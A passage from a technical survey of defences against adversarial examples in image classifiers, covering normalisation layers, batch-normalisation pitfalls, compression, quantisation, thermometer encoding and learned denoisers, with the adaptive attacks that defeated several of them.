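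A stable neural ODE is another way to reduce feature changes in a network that is already robust. It moves the features along a differential equation towards stable points, so that small disturbances should die out. On RobustBench, adding one such block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.58% to 71.28%. But when the testers built adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the version with the block, that version's accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.58%.

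## Input normalisation and normalisation layers

Nearly every image classifier rescales its inputs and features, and several different ways of doing this are called normalisation. Fixed standardisation shifts and scales every image by the same constants. Per-image normalisation uses each image's own brightness and contrast. Normalisation layers rescale features inside the network, often with statistics from a whole batch of images. Standardisation does not remove adversarial examples, but handling it incorrectly can make a network look robust when it is not. Batch normalisation, the usual normalisation layer in convolutional networks, can undo much of the benefit of adversarial training when developers mix clean and attacked images in one batch.

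### Standardisation and the budget

Standardisation computes z = (x − μ)/σ for each pixel value x, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its colour channel over the training set. Networks train more easily on inputs with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A pixel change of δ changes z by δ/σ. In CIFAR-10's red channel, σ is about 0.247 on the 0–1 pixel scale, so the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.127 after standardisation.

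If f is the network and z = (x − μ)/σ is the standardised input, the classifier is F(x) = f(z). Every image x′ within the pixel budget corresponds to exactly one standardised input z′ within the rescaled budget, and x′ fools F exactly when z′ fools f. Standardisation doesn't hide gradients either. The gradient with respect to x is the gradient with respect to z divided by σ. Since σ is positive, the two gradients have the same sign, so FGSM and PGD move each pixel in the same direction as before.

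Research on adversarial examples usually assumes that the attacker changes the pixels themselves, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, so a tester who attacks the standardised input directly has to convert the pixel budget. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), for example, defines ε on the 0–1 scale and converts both ε and the step size for standardised inputs. The tester also has to convert the valid pixel range, which in CIFAR-10's red channel runs from about −2 to 2 after standardisation. The ImageNet leaderboards described in *RobustBench* (2020) accept models with different preprocessing but apply the same limit of 4/255 to all of them.

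If a tester forgets the conversion and allows a change of 0.031 in z, pixels can change by only 0.031 × 0.247 = 0.0077, or about 2/255. In the first section, a budget of 0.05 fooled the linear classifier by lowering its score from 0.3 to −0.1. If the tester applies the same budget after dividing by 0.247, the real budget is 0.012, so the score falls by only 0.1 and the classifier seems to resist the attack.

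Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, used a perturbation budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 inputs that ranged from −2 to 2. This budget is about 1.9/255 in pixel values, although 0.03 looks like 8/255. One of their networks kept 52.9% accuracy without adversarial training, whereas such networks usually score close to zero at 8/255. They stated that they did not intend a formal security evaluation, and their comparisons between networks remain fair because each pair faced the same budget. But comparing the 52.9% with a RobustBench score would be badly misleading.

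Budget errors can also favour the attacker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) found that the perturbations in one published attack had accumulated beyond the 8/255 limit, and two of the attack's authors acknowledged the mistake. Testers can catch both kinds of error by converting each finished adversarial example back to pixels and measuring its largest difference from the original.

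### Whether the constants matter

The choice of σ may still affect what a network learns. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) studies this in vision transformers. If the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its standardised input, with both measured in the ℓ2 norm, then it changes by at most L/σ times a change in the pixels, where σ is the smallest of the three channel values. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, use values as low as 0.261. Many other vision transformers use 0.5, so for the same L their upper limit is lower by a factor of 1.91.

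Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several transformers on photographs of pets with each set of constants, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. Switching one CLIP model to the larger constants raised its accuracy on noisy images from 54.0% to 75.6%. For a transformer with ordinary supervised pre-training, accuracy rose only from 88.2% to 89.2%.

The formula cannot explain this difference, because it gives the same factor for both models. It also holds L fixed, but a network can cancel any change in σ by rescaling its first-layer weights. The constants probably matter through their interaction with the pre-trained weights. The experiment used random noise and no adversarial training, so it gives no reason to expect better robustness against attacks.

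### Per-image normalisation and whitening

Contrast normalisation subtracts each image's mean m(x) from every pixel and divides the result by the image's standard deviation s(x). This removes changes in overall brightness and contrast, which fixed standardisation leaves in place. Those changes account for only two of the 3,072 independent directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can vary, so a small change can still affect the normalised image in the other 3,070.

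For example, an image with the four pixel values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, so its normalised values are (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

| Change to the pixels | Normalised values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | – |
| All raised by 0.03 | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | None |
| Outer two raised and inner two lowered by 0.03 | (−1.20, −0.58, 0.31, 1.46) | Each value changes by 0.12 to 0.14 |

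Simply dividing 0.03 by 0.224 gives 0.13, so the patterned change passes through at almost full strength. Attacks on deep networks mostly use such patterns because the weights they exploit have different signs.

The operation is differentiable as long as the image has some contrast, and developers normally add a small constant to s(x) to avoid dividing by zero. PGD can therefore use its gradient, unlike that of bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values. The attacker only has to include the normalisation in the attack and recompute m and s at every step.

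Whitening also removes correlations between pixels. In the common ZCA version, developers compute a matrix from the training set and multiply every image by it, as *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) describes. They often use whitening alongside contrast normalisation, but whitening applies the same linear operation to every image instead of adjusting to each one. If the matrix is invertible, whitening removes no adversarial examples, for the same reason as standardisation.

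Whitening distorts the shape of the perturbation budget. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.95. ZCA whitening enlarges a change that moves both pixels the same way by a factor of 2.9, but one that moves them in opposite directions by a factor of 18. A single ε on the whitened scale therefore doesn't correspond to the pixel budget, so the tester should attack the original pixels through the whitening step. This is possible even when the whitening statistics depend on the current batch, because *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018) derives gradients that an attacker can use.

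There is little evidence on how these steps affect robustness. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) retrained networks on images with different contrast settings and found that higher contrast mostly increased robustness. In the best case, it improved a JPEG-compression defence against an iterative attack by more than 50%, but too much contrast could destroy useful features. These experiments set the contrast for a whole dataset and did not normalise each image. If the attack came after the contrast change, the same ε was smaller relative to the image content, which would make any classifier look more robust. There seems to be no controlled comparison of adversarial training with and without per-image normalisation, so claims that such normalisation strengthens a hybrid defence lack support.

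### Batch normalisation and mixed batches

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel h of a feature map:

h̃ = γ·(h − μ_B)/√(σ_B² + c) + β

During training, μ_B and σ_B² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch, c is a small constant, and the network learns γ and β. At inference, the layer uses running averages of the mean and variance from training. All of its values are then fixed, so it works like standardisation of the features and does not mask gradients.

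Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in each batch and recommended batch normalisation for scaling adversarial training to ImageNet. But an attack creates false activations across the feature maps, which changes the channel statistics. For example, a channel might have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4 on attacked ones. An evenly mixed batch then has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 2.56. Normalising with these values gives the clean features a standard deviation of 0.62 and the attacked ones 1.25, instead of the intended 1 for both.

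In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained and tested ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet with the same attacks and perturbation budget (16) as in the feature-denoising experiments. Some networks used separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and attacked images but shared all other weights. Others used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image.

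| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, shared statistics | – | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; attacked-image layers at inference | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; clean-image layers at inference | 79.3% | – |
| Clean and attacked | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

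Adding clean images to the batches lowered robust accuracy by 18.3 points. Using separate batch statistics for clean and adversarial images recovered nearly all of the loss, as did group normalisation, which is strong evidence that shared batch statistics caused most of it. Group normalisation also gave the best clean accuracy among the robust networks.

Networks with shared statistics also depended heavily on a strong inner attack. One network, trained with mixed batches, adversarial logit pairing and a ten-step inner attack, scored 47.3% against ten PGD steps but 3.3% against 2,000. With a thirty-step inner attack, the scores were 48.8% and 23.0%. Such large drops suggest that training had partly weakened the inner attack instead of removing adversarial examples, though it isn't clear why shared statistics would encourage this.

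At a perturbation budget of 8 on ImageNet, however, Xie and Yuille found that networks trained on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalisation withstood strong attacks. Earlier researchers had reported the same for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images bring the two sets of statistics closer together. The 18-point loss therefore does not predict results at the budgets most common today.

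### AdvProp and the choice of statistics

Separate statistics also help when the only goal is better accuracy on unattacked images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples as extra training data. Clean images pass through the main batch-normalisation layers, while auxiliary layers are used both to generate the adversarial images and to train on them.

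AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder test sets: 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains noise, blur and similar corruptions, and 7.0 on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks often misclassify. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without additional images. These gains require much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs, to match the computation of ordinary training, severely reduced its accuracy.

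AdvProp is not a defence against white-box attacks. When later researchers tested a ResNet-26 with separate normalisation statistics and used only the clean-image layers at inference, its accuracy under an automatic version of PGD was zero. A network with both sets of normalisation layers can be accurate or robust depending on which set the developer selects, but the developer doesn't know in advance which images an attacker has altered. A detector could choose between the sets, but the attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

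*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids having to choose between the two sets of layers at inference by using the clean-image layers only in training. At inference, all images pass through the layers trained on attacked images. This is practical, but it loses the high clean accuracy that the clean-image layers provide.

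### The claim that batch normalisation causes vulnerability

Galloway and colleagues claimed more broadly that batch normalisation makes networks vulnerable even without mixed batches. They compared ordinarily trained networks with and without it under 20-step PGD. The table gives their ℓ∞ budgets as approximate pixel values. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and VGG is a family of plain convolutional networks. In the ImageNet row, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

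| Network and dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy, without → with | PGD accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 3.8/255 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 1.9/255 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.9/255 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.6/255 | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, although the WideResNet "without" batch normalisation still had one such layer. Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalisation discards information carried by the mean and variance of the features. It also makes each image's representation depend on the other images in the batch, and stacking many of these layers can mix up classes that were initially separate.

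Their own experiments suggest that other training choices matter as much. On enlarged MNIST images, a small network scored 8.6% under attack with batch normalisation and 53.2% without it. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised these scores to 66.2% and 87.9% respectively. Batch normalisation still lowered the score, but the network with both batch normalisation and weight decay beat the one with neither. Developers often reduce weight decay when they add batch normalisation, which may account for part of the vulnerability in practice.

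None of these networks were adversarially trained, and the perturbation budgets were small. At 8/255, ordinarily trained networks fail almost completely with or without batch normalisation. The results support preferring other layers when robustness to small perturbations matters, but they do not establish that batch normalisation limits adversarial training.

### Adversarial training without batch normalisation

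Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. Their method, NoFrost, uses a type of ResNet that standardises each layer's weights instead of its features. They trained the network on ImageNet with equal weight on clean and attacked images, a ten-step inner attack and a budget of 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

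| ResNet-50 training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Reduced AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Clean and attacked images, with batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, with batch normalisation | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

Clean accuracy is 14.8 points higher than in the second row. Robust accuracy is 8.9 points higher under PGD but only 3.1 points higher under the stronger attacks, so the PGD result greatly overstates the gain in robustness. All the robust accuracies are low, partly because the budget is twice the usual one for ImageNet.

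NoFrost also did better than separate statistics on a smaller ResNet-26. Wang and colleagues blended the two sets of layers in varying proportions to trade clean accuracy for robustness. One blend was about as robust as NoFrost under an automatic version of PGD (6.27% against 6.34%), but its clean accuracy was 57.08%, compared with 70.13% for NoFrost.

The NoFrost paper attributes the improvement to removing mixed statistics, but its comparison with instance normalisation casts doubt on this. Instance normalisation computes statistics separately for each image, so it should also avoid mixing them. On the ResNet-26, however, it raised clean accuracy only from 52.65% to 56.78%, and PGD accuracy only from 10.55% to 11.06%. Most of NoFrost's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the standardised weights or information that instance normalisation removes. The study also lacks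 a baseline with batch normalisation trained only on attacked images, which Xie and Yuille had found to be far more robust than mixed training at a larger budget.

### Training mode and inference mode

Batch normalisation uses batch statistics in training and running averages at inference, so the same weights define two different classifiers. Under ordinary training, the two sets of statistics usually converge. Xie and Yuille found that under adversarial training, the batch and running variances of some channels still differed at the end. When they trained with the running averages for the last ten epochs, accuracy against 2,000 PGD steps rose from 39.2% to 42.2%. Four denoising blocks had added 3.4 points to the same baseline, but changing the statistics required no additional training.

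An evaluation can overstate robustness if the tester leaves a network with batch normalisation in training mode. Suppose an attack raises a channel by 0.5 in every image of a batch. In training mode, the batch mean also rises by 0.5, and subtracting it removes the shift. When users classify images one at a time in inference mode, the layer subtracts a fixed running mean instead, so the shift passes on to later layers.

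*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) found this effect in real networks, where replacing the running averages with statistics from the current test batch improved robustness. The paper rejects this as a practical remedy because it needs large batches, and proposes a different normalisation layer. Using test-batch statistics could also let attackers influence the classification of one image by changing others in the same batch.

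A different error occurs if the tester builds adversarial examples in training mode but measures accuracy in inference mode. The attack then follows the gradients of one classifier and is tested on another, much like a transfer attack, and some examples fail for that reason alone. Leaving the network in training mode can also update its running averages during the attack, which changes the model being tested. For a valid white-box result, the tester should switch to inference mode before the attack begins and keep the statistics fixed until the evaluation ends.

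### Normalisation in current robust networks

Vision transformers, which have many of the best ImageNet scores, normally use layer normalisation. It computes its statistics within each image and works the same way in training and inference, so mixed batches or a wrong mode setting can't distort them. This is a practical advantage, but the success of robust transformers isn't evidence that layer normalisation improves robustness, because they also differ from convolutional networks in architecture, scale and training data.

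Batch normalisation does not prevent high robustness. It is standard in WideResNets, the family of networks with the best CIFAR-10 results from adversarial training alone. The best-supported improvements for convolutional networks trained with large perturbation budgets and batches that mix clean and adversarial examples are group normalisation or separate batch statistics, and using running averages in the final epochs. These help by letting adversarial training work properly, not by blocking attacks. Fixed standardisation and whitening only make the network easier to optimise, so developers who report them as part of a defence should not expect them to improve robust accuracy.

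## Compression, quantisation and other fixed input transformations

Standardisation and whitening are reversible, so they can't remove an adversarial change. Rounding, smoothing and compression discard information, so they can remove one by turning the attacked image and its original into the same image. They also need little or no extra training. But an attacker who knows the transformation can look for changes that it doesn't remove. Against such attackers, fixed transformations have made ordinary networks almost no more robust. The best-documented combination with adversarial training, which uses thermometer encoding, was weaker against them than adversarial training alone.

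### Rounding pixel values

Bit-depth reduction limits the number of values a pixel can take. To reduce an image to i bits per colour channel, the defence multiplies each value on the 0–1 scale by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker more opportunities to construct adversarial examples.

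Quantising to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. A pixel of 100 rounds to 109, as does every value from 92 to 108, so rounding erases any change an attacker can make to it with a budget of 8. A pixel of 88 rounds to 73, but raising it by 4 takes it across a threshold and it rounds to 109, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 36.

These two effects cancel out for a linear classifier. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising a pixel by 8 takes it across a threshold about 22% of the time (8/36.4), and each crossing raises the output by 36.4, so the average rise is still 8. Rounding removes changes chosen without regard to its thresholds, but an attacker who chooses changes that cross them can shift the score about as far as before.

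Handwritten digits are an exception because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With one bit per pixel and a cut-off at 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Xu and colleagues found that this filter lowered clean accuracy on MNIST only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

### Median filters and the cost of smoothing

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If one pixel in a 3 × 3 window jumps to 255 while the other eight stay near 100, the median stays near 100 and the change disappears. If an attacker raises all nine pixels by 8, the median also rises by 8. The filter therefore works better against attacks that change a few pixels drastically than against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel.

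Xu and colleagues tested several filters in front of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, using eleven attacks on 100 images. The attacker knew the network but not the filter. The iterative attack in the table works like PGD without a random start, and it changed each pixel by at most about 2/255.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Iterative ℓ∞ attack | Average over eleven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
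| None | 94.84% | 8% | 2.27% |
| 5 bits per channel | 94.55% | 13% | 20.55% |
| 4 bits per channel | 93.11% | 29% | 44.82% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 46% | 53.00% |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.29% | 56% | 77.27% |

The filters that removed more attacks also lowered clean accuracy more, by up to 5.6 points for the median filter. On ImageNet, a 3 × 3 median filter lowered clean accuracy from 69.7% to 62.1%. The iterative attack, designed without knowledge of the filter and limited to a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, still fooled the network on nearly half the CIFAR-10 images in the defence's best case.

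Xu and colleagues proposed using feature squeezing as a detector rather than relying on a filter alone. The detector rejects an image if the network's output probabilities change too much after filtering. Combining several filters, it caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting 4–8% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 55% of examples from the iterative attack and 21% of those from FGSM.

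The adaptive attack by He, Wei and colleagues, described above, defeated an earlier version of this detector. When Xu and colleagues ran it on their final MNIST detector, it succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the perturbation, but on only 1% at ε = 0.3. The 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack had no gradient for the one-bit filter. It relied on random restarts to find a perturbation that remained adversarial after rounding, whereas BPDA would have supplied an approximate gradient.

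### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values. The encoder converts the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, then splits each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checkerboards. The encoder divides the strength of each pattern, called its coefficient, by a step size from a table and rounds the result. The decoder reverses the other operations but cannot undo the rounding. Step sizes are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, and researchers hoped that rounding would remove adversarial noise along with these patterns.

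Standard JPEG quantisation tables suit human vision, so Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, designed one for neural networks. They compared the strength of each frequency in clean images and in adversarial changes, and used larger quantisation steps for frequencies where the attack is relatively strong. They also skipped JPEG's colour conversion, which improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images in tests with the standard table.

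The smaller step size follows from a bound. If an attacker changes each of the 64 pixels in a block by at most ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. Zhang and Gao therefore set the step to 16ε, so that the largest possible change is half a step. The change is guaranteed to disappear only if the original coefficient is an exact multiple of the step. They designed the table for a perturbation of 1 on the 0–255 scale, which gives a step of 16. A coefficient of 38 then decodes to 32, but adding only 3 makes it decode to 48. The attacker cannot change all 64 coefficients by the maximum at once, but can choose those closest to a rounding threshold.

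Zhang and Gao combined this compression with training on compressed images that had random noise added, which takes less computation than the adversarial training it replaces. The table compares the result with the fast one-step training of Wong and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ten restarts | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
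| Fast adversarial training, 15 epochs | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Compression and noise, 14 epochs | 64.02% | 28.40% | 11.51 |
| Compression and noise, 28 epochs | 63.01% | 30.85% | 22.11 |

Noise training matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training only when it ran for almost twice as long, so its main advantage is about eight points of clean accuracy. The PGD figures also need caution, because training on random noise would not normally give this much protection. If the tested system included compression, PGD would have needed BPDA to get useful gradients through the rounding step.

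### Total variation minimisation and image quilting

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) studied cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and proposed two stronger transformations that rebuild the image. One of them reduces total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of five pixels, all at 100, has a total variation of zero. If an attacker changes the row to (108, 92, 108, 92, 108), its total variation rises to 64, although no pixel has changed by more than 8. An image with low total variation can therefore contain little fine adversarial noise.

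The defence drops each pixel value with a probability of 0.5 and looks for a simple image z that agrees with the values it kept:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z)

Here, x is the input, M is 1 for values the defence kept and 0 for values it dropped, ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, TV is the total variation, and λ = 0.03 sets the strength of the smoothing. The first term keeps z close to the input, and the second removes small variations.

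Image quilting rebuilds the input from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from clean ImageNet training images. The defence replaces each patch of the input with either the closest match in this collection or a random choice among the ten closest. Where the new patches overlap, it cuts them along lines where the seams show least. No pixel in the result comes from the attacker, but the attacker can still influence which clean patches the defence chooses.

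Both methods use operations that are hard to differentiate and, in their strongest versions, random choices. Guo and colleagues considered these properties the methods' main strength. They thought adversarial training was weaker in this respect because an attacker can differentiate through an adversarially trained network.

### From hidden to known transformations

Guo and colleagues tested their defences on ImageNet against what they called a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knew the network's weights but not the transformation. For each defence, they retrained a ResNet-50 on transformed images and compared it with a larger network trained by ensemble adversarial training. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 6% of the image's length.

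| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 41.06% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 48.41% |
| Image quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 22.23% |

An undefended ResNet-50 reaches about 76% accuracy on clean images, so the transformations reduce clean accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points even after retraining. The comparison with adversarial training under attack favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of the systems that used transformations. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did poorly even against this limited attacker.

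Athalye and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge. They averaged gradients over random crops, used BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and combined the two techniques for total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60% at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues considered, 1% of the image's length. The new attacks reduced this to 0% and made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time.

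Nearly all the measured protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about the transformation. The developers told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger if the details of the quilting stayed secret. Assuming secrecy changes the threat model, and secrecy is hard to maintain if the defence is public. Mucsányi and colleagues use the same five transformations as textbook examples of gradient obfuscation.

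### A filter in front of a robust network

None of those white-box results included adversarial training. The simplest hybrid places a filter in front of an adversarially trained network, and adding the filter takes almost no extra computation. Xu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with the one-bit filter and a PGD-trained network. Under PGD at ε = 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training, the adversarially trained network alone had 14.84% accuracy, an ordinary network behind the filter had 87.60%, and the combination had 94.21%.

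The attacker again did not know about the filter, so these figures do not measure white-box robustness. Some of the gain could still be real, because even at ε = 0.4 an attacker cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.1 or above 0.9. The attacker can flip only the grey pixels, which are mostly along the edges of the strokes.

Colour images have few such safe pixels, and a filter can move an image outside the region that adversarial training protects. A network trained at 8/255 has learned to classify images whose pixel values are within 8 intensity levels of those in a training image. Rounding to 4 bits can move a pixel by another 8.5 levels, so the attack and rounding together can move it by 16.5. At 3 bits, the total can reach 26. Rounding may therefore lower robust accuracy even if the network was robust without it.

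Developers can avoid this mismatch by training the network with the transformation in place. But the inner attack then has to account for the transformation, and if it does so poorly, the network trains on weak adversarial examples.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is a form of quantisation that changes how the network receives each pixel. Ordinary networks multiply a pixel value by a weight, so the result changes in proportion to the pixel value. The developers of thermometer encoding wanted to break this linear behaviour, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples.

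With l levels, the encoding replaces a value x between 0 and 1 with a row of l digits:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the value exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so the code is 1111110000. The row of ones grows as the value rises, like the column in a thermometer. The first layer now has a separate weight for each level, so it can respond strongly to a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and hardly at all to one from 0.7 to 0.8.

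At ε = 0.031, the attacker can move a pixel of 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing its code. A pixel of 0.68 can reach 0.711, which adds a seventh 1 to its code. With ten levels and evenly spread values, about 56% of pixels lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change their code.

PGD cannot train such a network directly, because the encoding has zero gradient almost everywhere. The developers therefore built an inner attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over the encoded values instead of the pixels. It replaces the hard choice between levels with adjustable scores, so the function it maximises is smooth. They used seven steps of this attack to generate the training examples.

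Athalye and colleagues instead attacked the pixels with BPDA, using this approximation on the backward pass:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, this gives (0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0), and rounding every entry up gives the true code. The first six entries each have a slope of 1, so the attacker adds up the loss gradients for those six levels to decide whether to raise or lower the pixel. The approximation is crude because the seventh level, which would switch on next if the attacker raised the pixel, contributes nothing to the sum. The attack still found far more adversarial examples than LS-PGA. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

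| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding only | LS-PGA | 50% |
| Thermometer encoding only | BPDA | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | LS-PGA | 80% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 67% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | BPDA | 30% |
| Adversarial training only | PGD | 47% |

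The 80% accuracy claimed for the hybrid was reproducible, but it measured resistance to LS-PGA, the same attack that had produced the training examples. The developers' own evaluation should have raised doubts before anyone designed a better attack, because a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than under the white-box LS-PGA. LS-PGA must therefore have been missing adversarial examples that existed within the perturbation budget.

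BPDA lowered accuracy by another 37 points, to 30%. The encoding alone had no robustness at this budget, so the remaining accuracy came from adversarial training. But adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding reduced accuracy by about a third. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to training against the comparatively weak LS-PGA. Retraining the hybrid with BPDA as the inner attack would test this explanation directly, with far less computation than the averaging attack on k-Winners-Take-All networks.

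### The high-level representation guided denoiser

Developers can train a network to remove adversarial changes instead of using a fixed filter. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a U-Net to make attacked ImageNet images match their originals pixel by pixel. At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, it removed more than 60% of the average pixel difference. Yet the accuracy of Inception v3, which classified the denoised images, fell slightly, from 14.4% without the denoiser to 13.8% with it. The remaining noise grew through the classifier's layers until it was almost as strong at the top as without the denoiser.

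They therefore changed what the denoiser had to match. If x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f_l the classifier's output at layer l, the new training loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where the norm adds up the absolute differences. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the denoiser learns. In the version that compares logits, accuracy under the same attacks rose to 69.2%, against 58.0% for an Inception v3 from ensemble adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only half a point, from 76.7% to 76.2%. The denoised images differed more from the originals than the attacked images did, so the denoiser was partly adding helpful changes of its own instead of removing noise.

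Liao and colleagues called some of these tests white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks were oblivious, meaning that the attacker knew the classifier but ignored the denoiser. The training examples came from attacks on three ordinary classifiers, so they also didn't include any attack designed against the denoiser.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded. They did not need BPDA because the denoiser is a differentiable network with no random steps. The original evaluation had not used the denoiser's gradients.

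Liao and colleagues won the 2017 competition with a hybrid version of their defence. They trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of which came from ensemble adversarial training, and averaged the logits. The system competed against 106 other teams, had a normalised score of 0.953 against 0.924 for the runner-up, and took less than half as long per evaluation.

In the five-attack test described in the section on feature denoising, the same winner scored only 0.04%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted an image only if the system classified it correctly under all five attacks. A system with 80% accuracy under each attack can still score zero if every image is misclassified under one of them. This stricter rule is still closer to what a defence faces, because an attacker can try several attacks and keep whichever works. The perturbation budget had also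 doubled, from the 16 used to train the denoisers to 32.

### Training the denoiser and classifier together

A fixed classifier may handle denoised images badly because it never trained on them. Hybrid adversarial training, a method from 2022, addresses this by training a U-Net denoiser and the classifier in alternation:

1. Generate adversarial examples that fool the current classifier.
2. Train the denoiser to restore the original images and to produce outputs that the classifier labels correctly.
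3. Train the classifier on clean images, attacked images and the denoised versions of both.

The classifier therefore processes four versions of every image, which adds to the computation needed for the inner attack and the denoiser. The method's developers tested it with five attacks: FGSM, 20-step PGD, DeepFool (which repeatedly moves towards the nearest estimated decision boundary), PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and a momentum method that accumulates gradients over several steps. The table gives most of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 for a WideResNet-34-10, with two kinds of adversarial loss.

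| Adversarial loss | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Momentum | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Mądry and colleagues | 89.20% | 93.99% | 94.78% | 95.02% | 75.41% |
| TRADES | 90.58% | 80.07% | 71.69% | 76.44% | 71.98% |

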